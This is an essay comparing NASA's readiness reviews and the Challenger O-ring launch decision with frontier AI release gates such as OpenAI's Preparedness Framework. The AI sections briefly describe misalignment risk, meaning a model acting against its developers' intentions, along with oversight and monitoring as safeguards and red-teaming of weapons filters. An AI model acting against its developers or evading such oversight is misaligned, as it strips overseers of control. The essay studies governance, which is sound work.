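# NASA flight readiness reviews and the Challenger launch decision as precedent for AI release gates

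## Readiness reviews and release gates explained

A flight readiness review is the formal meeting, held after a chain of lower reviews, at which NASA certifies that a vehicle and its mission are ready to fly. On 15 January 1986, NASA held this review for mission 51-L of the space shuttle Challenger and certified it as ready. Thirteen days later, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a joint of one of the two solid rocket boosters. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, had advised against launching in the cold.

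Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, now face a similar decision. Before they release a model or use it more widely inside the company, their staff test it for dangerous abilities, compare the results with conditions the company set earlier, and make a recommendation to someone who can approve or refuse. This decision point is called a release gate. In both settings, an organisation that wants to go ahead has to judge its own readiness on incomplete evidence and under time pressure.

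Three questions apply to every case that follows. Did the people who wanted to launch have to show that it was safe, or did the people who objected have to show that it was unsafe? What happened to objections as they moved up the management chain? Who could stop the launch?

### The chain of reviews in 1986

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, described the review process in its 1986 report. NASA managed the shuttle at four levels. Level I was headquarters, where Jesse Moore was Associate Administrator for Space Flight. Level II was the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Level III consisted of the project managers, each responsible for one part of the vehicle; Lawrence Mulloy, at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, was responsible for the boosters. Level IV was the contractors.

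Instructions went down this chain and certificates came back up. Moore set the date of the top review in a message of 13 December 1985, and in early January officials at Kennedy, Johnson and Marshall sent out instructions for the preparatory steps. Each contractor then had to certify in writing to its NASA project manager that its element was ready to fly. Joseph Kilminster signed for Thiokol on 9 January.

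The Level III reviews came next, and Marshall added a presentation to its center director. The director of Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where the shuttle launched, chaired a review of the launch support equipment. At Level II, each part of the program then confirmed to Aldrich that it had finished manufacture, assembly, test and checkout, and passed on the contractors' certification that design and performance were up to standard.

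Moore chaired the Level I review, a conference held about two weeks before launch. NASA's chief engineer, the program manager, the center directors, the project managers and senior people from the contractors attended. On 23 January, Moore issued the finding that 51-L was ready to fly, pending open work, a satisfactory countdown and a few remaining action items.

In principle, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to fly, since nothing moves up until somebody has signed for it. But each signer relies on what the levels below report, so Moore could consider only what Level III had decided to present. The Presidential Commission found that the several inches of paper in the readiness chain for 51-L contained no mention of the O-ring problem.

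The Mission Management Team took over responsibility for the shuttle's readiness 48 hours before launch and kept it until after landing. The day before each scheduled launch, the team held a structured meeting called L-1 to close out open work, hear about any new anomalies, and review the weather at the launch and emergency landing sites. The L-1 meeting for 51-L took place on 25 January. The only open issue was an approaching cold front, with rain and temperatures in the mid-sixties Fahrenheit.

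The launch slipped, and the team met twice more on 27 January. Shortly after noon it called off that day's attempt because of crosswinds. It then asked everyone concerned whether a launch within 24 hours was feasible and whether they saw any constraints, and nobody mentioned the boosters. By two o'clock the forecast was for about eleven hours of temperatures in the low twenties. The managers discussed water drains, showers and the fire suppression system, decided to switch on heaters in the orbiter, and went ahead with the countdown and fuelling. Team members were to review the situation and call if a problem came up.

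That instruction shifted the burden to whoever had a concern. Earlier in the month a contractor had to sign that its hardware was ready, but by the afternoon before launch it could signal readiness by saying nothing. Thiokol's engineers did raise concerns that evening in a teleconference with Marshall and Kennedy, but Aldrich and Moore were never told.

On launch day, NASA works from launch commit criteria, which are written limits on conditions such as temperature and wind. Their advantage is that people agree on them before there is a rocket waiting to launch. In the go/no-go poll that follows, each responsible party in turn states "go" or "no-go". The poll collects only what people already know and are willing to say aloud. It involves no new tests, so a party that has not heard of a problem will answer "go" in good faith.

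### Constraints, waivers and Criticality 1

These meetings relied on a large body of written requirements, and the history of a single bolt gives a fair idea of how NASA meant them to work. The *NASA Pre-Launch Activities Team Report*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report by NASA's own investigators, describes technicians tightening a stud that held Challenger's right-hand booster to the launch platform. The procedure called for a stretch of at least 0.0599 inch, and they got 0.0570. They wrote a problem report, marked it as no constraint on stacking the rest of the booster, and carried on. When they returned to the stud, they got only 0.0559. They replaced a leaking tensioning tool and got 0.0559 again. They then fitted a new stud, reached 0.0604 and closed the report.

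The O-rings carried far more risk than the stud. Since December 1982, NASA had listed them as Criticality 1, its label for a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. In July 1985, after engineers found erosion on a secondary O-ring from an earlier flight, a sign that the primary seal had failed, NASA placed a launch constraint on later flights. A launch constraint is a recorded problem that blocks flight until someone resolves it or grants a waiver, a formal decision to fly anyway.

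According to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy imposed the O-ring constraint and then waived it six times in a row before 51-L. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. Nobody could close the report on the stud until the stud met its required value, whereas the manager responsible for the O-rings could waive their constraint just by signing.

NASA's investigators concluded that the flight readiness review for 51-L had followed established procedures but that critical booster safety issues had gone unaddressed. On this precedent, a company's report that it followed its release procedure is weak evidence that it addressed critical safety issues.

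NASA still holds the review and takes the poll. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026), the agency completed the review for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, on 12 March 2026 and polled "go" for a launch attempt on 1 April, pending completion of the remaining open work. Moore attached the same condition in January 1986. The main change came after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when NASA created technical authorities, engineering or safety officials who own requirements and waivers and do not report to the program manager. Someone in Mulloy's position would now need their agreement.

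### The steps of an AI release gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the fullest description of a gate at the company. OpenAI uses this policy to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release as it stands. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI applies the gate to every frontier model it plans to release and to some systems that only its own staff will use.

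The first step is capability testing. Staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a dangerous level. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best supporting software available, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. They can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies, expert attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, and outside evaluation. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

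A test of this sort proves less than the stud test, which measures a physical property of the stud, its stretch. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model as a lower bound on its abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

OpenAI then compares the model with two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk. In cybersecurity, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at Critical brings a new kind of threat, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Test scores alone do not determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI describes that finding as a holistic judgment on all the evidence.

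OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet new laws in California and the European Union, reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Doubt then counts against the model, the opposite of how doubt was treated on the afternoon of 27 January 1986. OpenAI gives this as an example of past caution, but it is not a binding rule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical designation, made in September 2026 for the cyber abilities of a model called Astra.

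When a model reaches the High threshold, the company must show before release that its safeguards are good enough. For a model at Critical, it must show this while the model is still in development. Crossing either threshold does not by itself stop a release. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could occur, matches each with a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguard works and estimates the remaining risk.

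Developers may address the risk of malicious use by arguing that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trusted customers have access. They may address the risk of misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions, by arguing that it cannot carry out the harm alone, that it follows instructions dependably, or that oversight would stop it.

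Evidence for such claims can be fairly concrete. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for breaking through its own filters on chemical and biological weapons that would match or exceed everything outside participants in its bounty programme could find. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company recorded the goal as complete in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it had run from April to September. This is a real test, but Anthropic chose it, ran it and judged the result itself.

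In the fourth step, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and makes an internal recommendation. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating the risk. An executive then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

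Last, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where it considers them necessary.

Release gates have recently come to include more stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier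 AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Who decides

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, the final say on "deployment go/no-go decisions". The same leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

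These provisions date from April 2025 and have remained in place through several later announcements. OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach when it published the newer governance document in May, and that document refers readers to Appendix B for the details of deployment governance. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said it was rewriting the framework. The November account still includes the advisory group and the board committee, but in looser terms, with determinations that "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

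*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have arranged final approval differently. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final determination together and informed the board. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, to approve the company's response when a model neared a threshold. Both companies have since revised these documents, so these arrangements may no longer apply.

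ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, from November 2026, reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire now have access to OpenAI's internal models and systems as outside assessors. They can examine and report, but under the 2025 framework an outside opinion is one input to the advisory group, and the chief executive still makes the go/no-go decision.

### Where the two processes correspond

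| AI step | Nearest NASA step in 1986 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Test and checkout behind the Level IV certificate | A model's test result is a floor on its abilities |
| Comparison with thresholds | Criticality 1 label | The label belongs to a part; a threshold applies to the whole model |
| Safeguards | Resolving a launch constraint | Safeguards must keep working for as long as people use the model |
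| Internal recommendation | Level III and Level II reviews | One group does the work of two levels |
| Executive decision | Level I review | OpenAI's board can reverse it |
| System card | None | The company writes it for the public |
| None | L-1 meeting and launch-day poll | OpenAI's framework has no final round in which each party answers in turn |

A model above the High threshold can still be released with enough protection around it. In that respect, the threshold works like NASA's Criticality 1 label, which indicated how bad a failure would be but left managers to decide whether to fly. A launch commit criterion is also a written limit, but wind above that limit stops a launch.

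OpenAI has a rough counterpart to NASA's waivers. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections, OpenAI lets itself lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Mulloy's waivers needed no announcement, and his superiors never heard of them, but nothing in the shuttle's readiness process let a manager cite a competitor's lower standard as a reason to fly.

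## How the O-ring problem passed through the reviews before 1986

People inside the project knew about the trouble with the booster seals. Engineers at Marshall objected to the joint in 1977, more than three years before the first shuttle flew. In August 1985, managers from Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on it in detail, but the readiness papers for Challenger's last flight did not mention it. Most of what happened in between is documented, and many of the decisions seemed reasonable to the people who made them.

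### The joint and its two seals

Technicians assembled each booster motor at the launch site by stacking four steel segments filled with solid propellant. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, a tongue on the rim of the upper segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped channel on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the motor and closed the gap between the tang and the inner wall of the channel. Putty filled the space between the segments on the propellant side.

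According to the Presidential Commission, the designers meant the pressure inside the motor at ignition to push the putty outwards like a piston and compress the air in front of it. The compressed air would force the first ring, the primary, into the gap and seal it. If the primary failed, gas pressure would drive the secondary ring into place in the same way. The primary had to seal almost at once, because the rising pressure also bent the metal and widened the gap.

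Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rubber O-rings. Flights then showed two kinds of damage. In impingement erosion, a narrow jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and ate into a ring that had already sealed. In blow-by, gas got past a ring before it had sealed, burning the ring and leaving soot behind it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described this as a race between the ring sealing and the ring burning away. Blow-by was more alarming because it meant the seal had been open while the motor was firing.

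Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together, and the single O-ring could take the pressure but normally did not have to. In Thiokol's joint, the rings had to take the pressure, with only putty in front of them. Thiokol had first proposed two different kinds of seal, which depended on different manufacturing tolerances. Partly to make assembly easier, and with NASA's agreement, it switched to two seals of the same kind, which meant that one bad fit could weaken both.

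### Objections before the first flight

In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The steel held, but instruments at a joint showed the tang and clevis bending apart, although the design analysis had predicted they would press together. This bending, which engineers called joint rotation, opened the gap at the primary O-ring by as much as 0.052 inch. Thiokol reported it to Marshall, doubted it would cause significant problems, and scheduled no further tests of it.

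Marshall's engineers took the problem far more seriously than Thiokol did. In October 1977 Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and recommended a redesigned tang. He then drafted two memoranda, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and the second warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal completely. The Presidential Commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Ray also took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Officials at one of them thought NASA was using the ring beyond its intended design and suggested a different type of seal.

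In 1980 a committee reviewing the whole shuttle asked for more tests of the joint, including a burst test with one ring removed. The booster program answered that its existing and planned tests were enough. That November, NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R. The R stands for redundant, meaning that losing both rings could destroy the vehicle but each ring backed up the other. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed above about 40 per cent of maximum pressure. Aldrich, who later became program manager, told the Commission that he would have called that Criticality 1.

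Marshall's management accepted this view after new tests in May 1982, and in December removed the R from the joint's criticality rating. The shuttle's rules required this kind of subsystem to survive one failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks approved it for headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Aldrich and another manager told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that the mission could fly, but Weeks denied that the waiver was connected to the launch.

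Glynn Lunney, the program manager at the time, explained that he had expected two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. The waiver did not include that exception. In effect, managers had signed a document that treated the secondary ring as unreliable, while still believing they could usually count on it. Problem reports at Marshall and Thiokol kept the 1R label, which was still in Marshall's tracking system five weeks after the accident.

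### Damage on the flights

O-ring erosion first occurred in flight on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981. A jet of gas cut 0.053 inch into a primary ring, the deepest damage ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. No one reported the damage at the top-level review for the next mission, and Marshall did not enter it in the problem-tracking system it used for other flight anomalies.

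O-ring erosion was not formally reported until after mission 41-B, the tenth flight, in February 1984. Inspectors found damage in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the motor case. Thiokol filed a problem report and argued for continuing to fly. It calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed under high pressure. Marshall concluded that erosion need not hold up future launches, although the margin between the two figures was about five per cent.

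George Morefield, chief engineer at United Space Boosters, wrote to Mulloy that he thought the shuttle's booster joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's, and recommended a panel on the putty. Headquarters accepted that some erosion might occur and approved the next mission, but asked for a formal review of the sealing procedures, due at the end of May 1984. Thiokol sent a plan that month and its final answer in August 1985, after eight more flights.

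A safety test called the leak check caused part of the problem. After assembly, technicians pumped gas into the space between the two O-rings to see whether they sealed. At low pressure the putty alone could hold the gas and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them at ignition. At the nozzle joint, anomalies occurred on 12 per cent of flights before the first increase, on 56 per cent after it, and on 88 per cent once the pressure reached 200. Mulloy agreed at the hearings that holes in the putty were the main cause of erosion and that the leak check was one cause of the holes.

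NASA had reduced the chance of flying with an undetected faulty ring, but in exchange it damaged many more rings. An engineer could defend that trade as long as the damage had a dependable upper limit, so the 0.090-inch figure mattered a great deal.

The next serious warning was mission 51-C in January 1985, the coldest launch to that date. Hot gas got past primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Mulloy ordered a recap of every erosion incident for the next readiness review. The resulting 18-page briefing mentioned cold as a factor and described the condition as acceptable. For the Level I review on 21 February, it was cut to one chart that did not mention temperature. The chart listed redundancy as one reason for accepting the risk, although Marshall had stopped classifying the joint as redundant more than two years earlier.

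### A constraint on the wrong joint

On 25 June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from mission 51-B, flown in April. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The secondary had eroded by 0.032 inch but had held. In February a Level III review had put the expected maximum erosion at 0.070 inch for the primary and 0.004 inch for the secondary. Mulloy explained that the calculated limit, which NASA had relied on for more than a year, applied only if the primary ring sealed.

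This damage led to the launch constraint of July 1985, which covered the nozzle joint. The field joint, the kind that failed on Challenger, had no constraint, although NASA had already concluded that its secondary ring was not a dependable backup. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Presidential Commission, asked Mulloy why. She said that if the erosion analysis had been wrong for the nozzle, it was suspect for the field joint as well. Mulloy replied that his team had traced the nozzle failure to a leak check at only 100 pounds per square inch, which could miss a bad ring, and that the field joints were already being checked at 200.

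That answer covered one way a ring could fail to seal, but not the holes in the putty. Moore heard a similar account at the July readiness review and concluded that a leak check at 200 pounds would minimise or eliminate erosion. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody told him that all four nozzle joints already flown after checks at that pressure had eroded.

People at Marshall also disagreed about what a constraint required. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint stood until someone had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight in question. Mulloy described a looser practice, in which his staff presented the latest damage at the readiness review and checked that it lay within their experience. Earlier erosion thus became part of the case for flying, although the 1980 definition ruled out any flight on which a manager expected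 more erosion. Inspectors found erosion or signs of heat on a nozzle ring after five of the six flights for which Mulloy waived the constraint.

Headquarters got its fullest account of the O-ring problem on 19 August 1985. Marshall and Thiokol went through every known case, called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical concern, and recommended faster work on a fix. They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought the briefing contained enough information to require corrective action before the next flight.

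Thiokol announced a task force the following day. Boisjoly had already warned his management, on 31 July, that a failure like the one on 51-B could happen in a field joint and kill people. In October, Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When asked whether he had told anyone, he said he had, but "not to the right people".

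### How the problem dropped out of the papers

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memorandum giving 17 reasons for closing the O-ring reports, including test results and the work of the task force, although nobody had yet fixed the joint. When Rogers asked Russell why he had proposed closing the problem at that point, Russell said it was "because I was asked to do it."

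Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project at Marshall, testified that they had rejected the request to close the O-ring problem because it was unresolved. Staff who ran the tracking system nevertheless marked it closed. Normally a quality representative received a list of open problems and checked that each came up at the readiness review. This time, Wear said, the representative was not prompted to raise the O-ring problem.

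The dates only partly fit that account. The entry declaring the problem closed is dated 23 January 1986, eight days after the Level I review. The only relevant entry before the review, dated 18 December, recorded that Thiokol's request to close the problem had arrived. Mulloy and Wear also said that the constraint had remained in force and Mulloy had waived it for Challenger, but the Commission found no record of a seventh waiver.

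The O-ring material presented to reviewers had been shrinking well before then. The Rogers Commission collected the O-ring charts from the readiness reviews in an appendix, which has 49 for mission 51-F in July 1985, one for 51-J in the autumn, one for 61-C in the winter, and none for 51-L. Field-joint blow-by appeared again on mission 61-A in October, but the Level I review for the next flight did not discuss it. The tracking practice was to follow up only anomalies outside previous experience, so each case of damage made the next one easier to leave out.

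### The schedule and the safety staff

NASA had sold the shuttle as routine and economical transport, and it had to fly often to be economical. The Presidential Commission found that an early plan called for a mission a week. By 1985 the goal was 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, which the Commission doubted it could have achieved.

The strain affected spare parts, crew training and the workforce at Kennedy. NASA needed about 50,000 spare items to support 12 flights a year but had received only 32,000 by the time the stock should have been complete. Technicians therefore took parts from one orbiter to prepare another, and Challenger received 45 of about 300 required parts this way before its last mission. The two training simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. At Kennedy, many contract employees worked 72 hours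 a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch on 6 January 1986.

The pace of flights meant that NASA held Challenger's Level I review while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters on 19 January, four days after the review, and found O-ring erosion in a field joint and further damage at both nozzles. If NASA had required inspectors to report on the previous flight before anyone certified the next vehicle, the reviewers would have had this evidence.

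Schedule pressure is harder to link to any particular O-ring decision. The Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the launch and found no evidence of outside pressure. There is clearer evidence of pressure inside the program, such as the disputed timing of the 1983 waiver and the push to close old problem reports. But this evidence shows haste in handling the problem, and the written case for flying was based throughout on erosion depths and test results.

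NASA also had a safety organisation to catch what hurried managers missed. The chief engineer, who was responsible for it, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. The Presidential Commission concluded that the office therefore lacked independence from the people it was supposed to check.

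In 1983 the program office approved a proposal from the safety director at Johnson to streamline the reporting rules for routine operations. Under the new rules, project managers no longer had to report most flight safety problems or trends to Level II. None of Marshall's monthly lists of open problems in 1984 and 1985 went to Level II management. The single copy sent to Johnson went to an engineer in flight control.

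No one at Marshall analysed the trend either. Wiley Bunn, its director of reliability and quality assurance, said afterwards that the trend would have been obvious if his people had assembled the data properly. The Commission wrote that more than half the missions from 41-B onwards had damage in a field joint, but its own flight table shows such damage on six of the 15 flights from 41-B to 61-C, compared with one of the first nine. Including nozzle joints raises the count for those 15 flights to 12. On either count the change was large, and it began when the leak-check pressure went up.

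### Past success as evidence of safety

The physicist Richard Feynman began his appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by noting that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

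The flight history of solid rockets was closer to the engineers' estimates of the risk. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that these were uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

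Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with managers, about the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. Management again said 1 in 100,000.

Twenty-four safe flights could not settle the argument because they were likely under all but the most pessimistic of these estimates. Feynman's main point was that the designers had not expected erosion, so its appearance on these flights showed that they did not understand the joint. Officials treated each safe return as support for the next launch, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

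Feynman especially criticized the claim that the joint had a safety factor of three. Erosion on 51-C had reached a third of the ring's radius, and in a test the ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. He compared the joint to a bridge designed to carry three times the expected load, as a reserve against unknown stresses and flawed material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the reserve is gone, because the design never allowed for a crack.

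The model used to predict erosion had a similar weakness. Part of it was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and the data points differed from the curve by up to a factor of two in either direction. Errors of that size were therefore to be expected from the fit alone, before considering how strong the gas jet might be, so a five per cent margin meant very little.

### Rival explanations

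The Presidential Commission attributed the launch decision largely to failures in communication, and to a management structure that let flight safety problems bypass key managers. Much of the earlier record supports this. An 18-page analysis was cut to one chart as it moved up through the reviews, a rule change stopped Marshall's problem reports from reaching Level II, and Marshall did not tell the higher levels about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to.

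Poor communication cannot explain the decisions of people who knew about the problem. Mulloy imposed the constraint himself and kept waiving it. Headquarters accepted some O-ring erosion in March 1984 and received a full briefing in August 1985. Both times, it received the information with a recommendation to fly, and NASA continued flying.

A U.S. House committee that ran its own inquiry in 1986 put more weight on poor technical judgment by NASA and Thiokol over several years. It also accepted that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure to fly by pushing for a reliable schedule at competitive prices. The committee's diagnosis fits the engineering record well. Managers relied on a narrow margin from an uncertain model and kept citing a backup seal that their own documents had ruled out. When the damage exceeded the prediction, they found a cause for that one case and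 left the field joint alone.

Still, NASA had good technical judgment to draw on. Ray and Miller identified the central weakness before the first flight, and Morefield, Boisjoly and Ebeling saw much of the rest. The House committee's explanation must therefore also account for why weaker judgments prevailed over sounder ones year after year.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the acceptance of the O-ring problem to NASA's culture. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises her work, that culture combined production pressure and demands for businesslike efficiency with deference to hierarchy and rule-following, and people in it came by small steps to treat as normal what they would once have considered a deviation. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, and the same theory has since been used to explain NASA's acceptance of the foam strikes that destroyed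 Columbia. On her account, people can reach a disastrous decision while following the procedures and without knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

The changing standard for O-ring erosion closely fits her theory. The original design allowed for none. Then 0.053 inch of erosion occurred without harm, 0.090 inch became the accepted limit, and after erosion of 0.171 inch the team revised its explanation and carried on. At the hearings Mulloy agreed that unexpected erosion had at first been a bad sign, and that even after a primary ring had failed to seal, the project had accepted the condition on the grounds that some margin remained. Much of this took place in formal reviews, with charts, and Mulloy's January 1985 order for a full recap is hard to reconcile with an attempt at concealment.

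Her account of people following rules fits the evidence less well. Marshall broke a reporting rule by not telling Level II about the constraint, and Mulloy treated a constraint as much weaker than the written definition made it. NASA processed the 1983 waiver outside the board that normally controlled such requirements, although the board's representatives signed it. Not everyone came to see the damage as normal, either. Ebeling, for example, wanted to stop shipping motors.

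Of the three explanations, Vaughan's best explains the conduct of the booster managers, if we add that they bent some of the rules. The Commission's better explains the conduct of Moore and Aldrich, who never learned of the constraint. The two explanations imply different remedies. With better reporting, Moore would have known about the constraint, but the responsible manager would still have told him that the joint was safe to fly. To stop the standard from drifting, NASA needed a limit that the booster project could not revise by itself, and someone outside the project with the authority to enforce it.

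## The night before Challenger's launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger with its O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The booster project had never had such a limit. Thiokol's managers backed the advice, then reversed it little more than two hours later. Most of the people involved testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. They largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about what some of the remarks meant. All times below are Eastern.

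### The alarm in Utah

NASA was the first to ask about the cold. At about one o'clock, after the day's launch attempt was called off, Wear asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the forecast, given what it had said about cold after mission 51-C a year earlier. The manager telephoned Thiokol's plant in Utah. At about 2:30 Ebeling called together Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, and several others. Within an hour they agreed that the forecast temperatures were far below any at which the motor had flown or been qualified.

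Ebeling then called Allan McDonald, the director of Thiokol's motor project, who was at Kennedy for the launch. McDonald got the latest forecast, which was 22°F before dawn and about 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38. He asked Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a minimum launch temperature and give their reasons. McDonald wanted the engineers, not the program managers, to make this decision.

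The first teleconference began at 5:45. Thiokol explained its concern and said it thought NASA should wait until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, who was at Kennedy, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed more data and people. They arranged a second call for the evening.

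Lovingood suggested that William Lucas, Marshall's director, should join that call, and that Reinartz should alert Aldrich, the program manager. At about 6:30 he called Reinartz again and said that if Thiokol persisted, NASA should not launch. Reinartz and Mulloy went to Lucas's motel room at about seven and told him about the concern. Reinartz did not recall passing on the suggestion that Lucas join the call. He told the Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

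### Thiokol's advice against launching

The second call started at 8:45 and connected 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. They worked from faxed charts, some handwritten because Thiokol was still preparing them when the transmission began.

The engineers' argument was about timing, because a ring had to seal before the joint opened too far. According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol had told Marshall in August 1985 that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal from 170 to 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that. Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. Boisjoly compared the difference to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the cold delayed the primary ring, gas might get past it too late for the secondary ring to take over.

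Thompson had measured this effect in early 1985. According to Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), he squeezed an O-ring between two plates, brought them to a chosen temperature, and then separated the plates slightly at close to the speed at which a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But in a real motor, gas pressure also pushes the ring into place, and the joints had sealed in four test motors fired with O-rings at 47°F to 50°F. Thompson's results showed that cold made sealing harder but could not show the temperature at which a joint would fail.

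The evidence from flights was also incomplete. On 51-C, with O-rings at 53°F, hot gas had got past two primary rings and left black soot in the grease behind them. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past O-rings on mission 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot on 51-C was much worse and that this showed temperature mattered. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and that he and Thompson had been trying to get more data since October.

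Lund presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the advice of his engineers. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. He later explained that Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data had appalled him.

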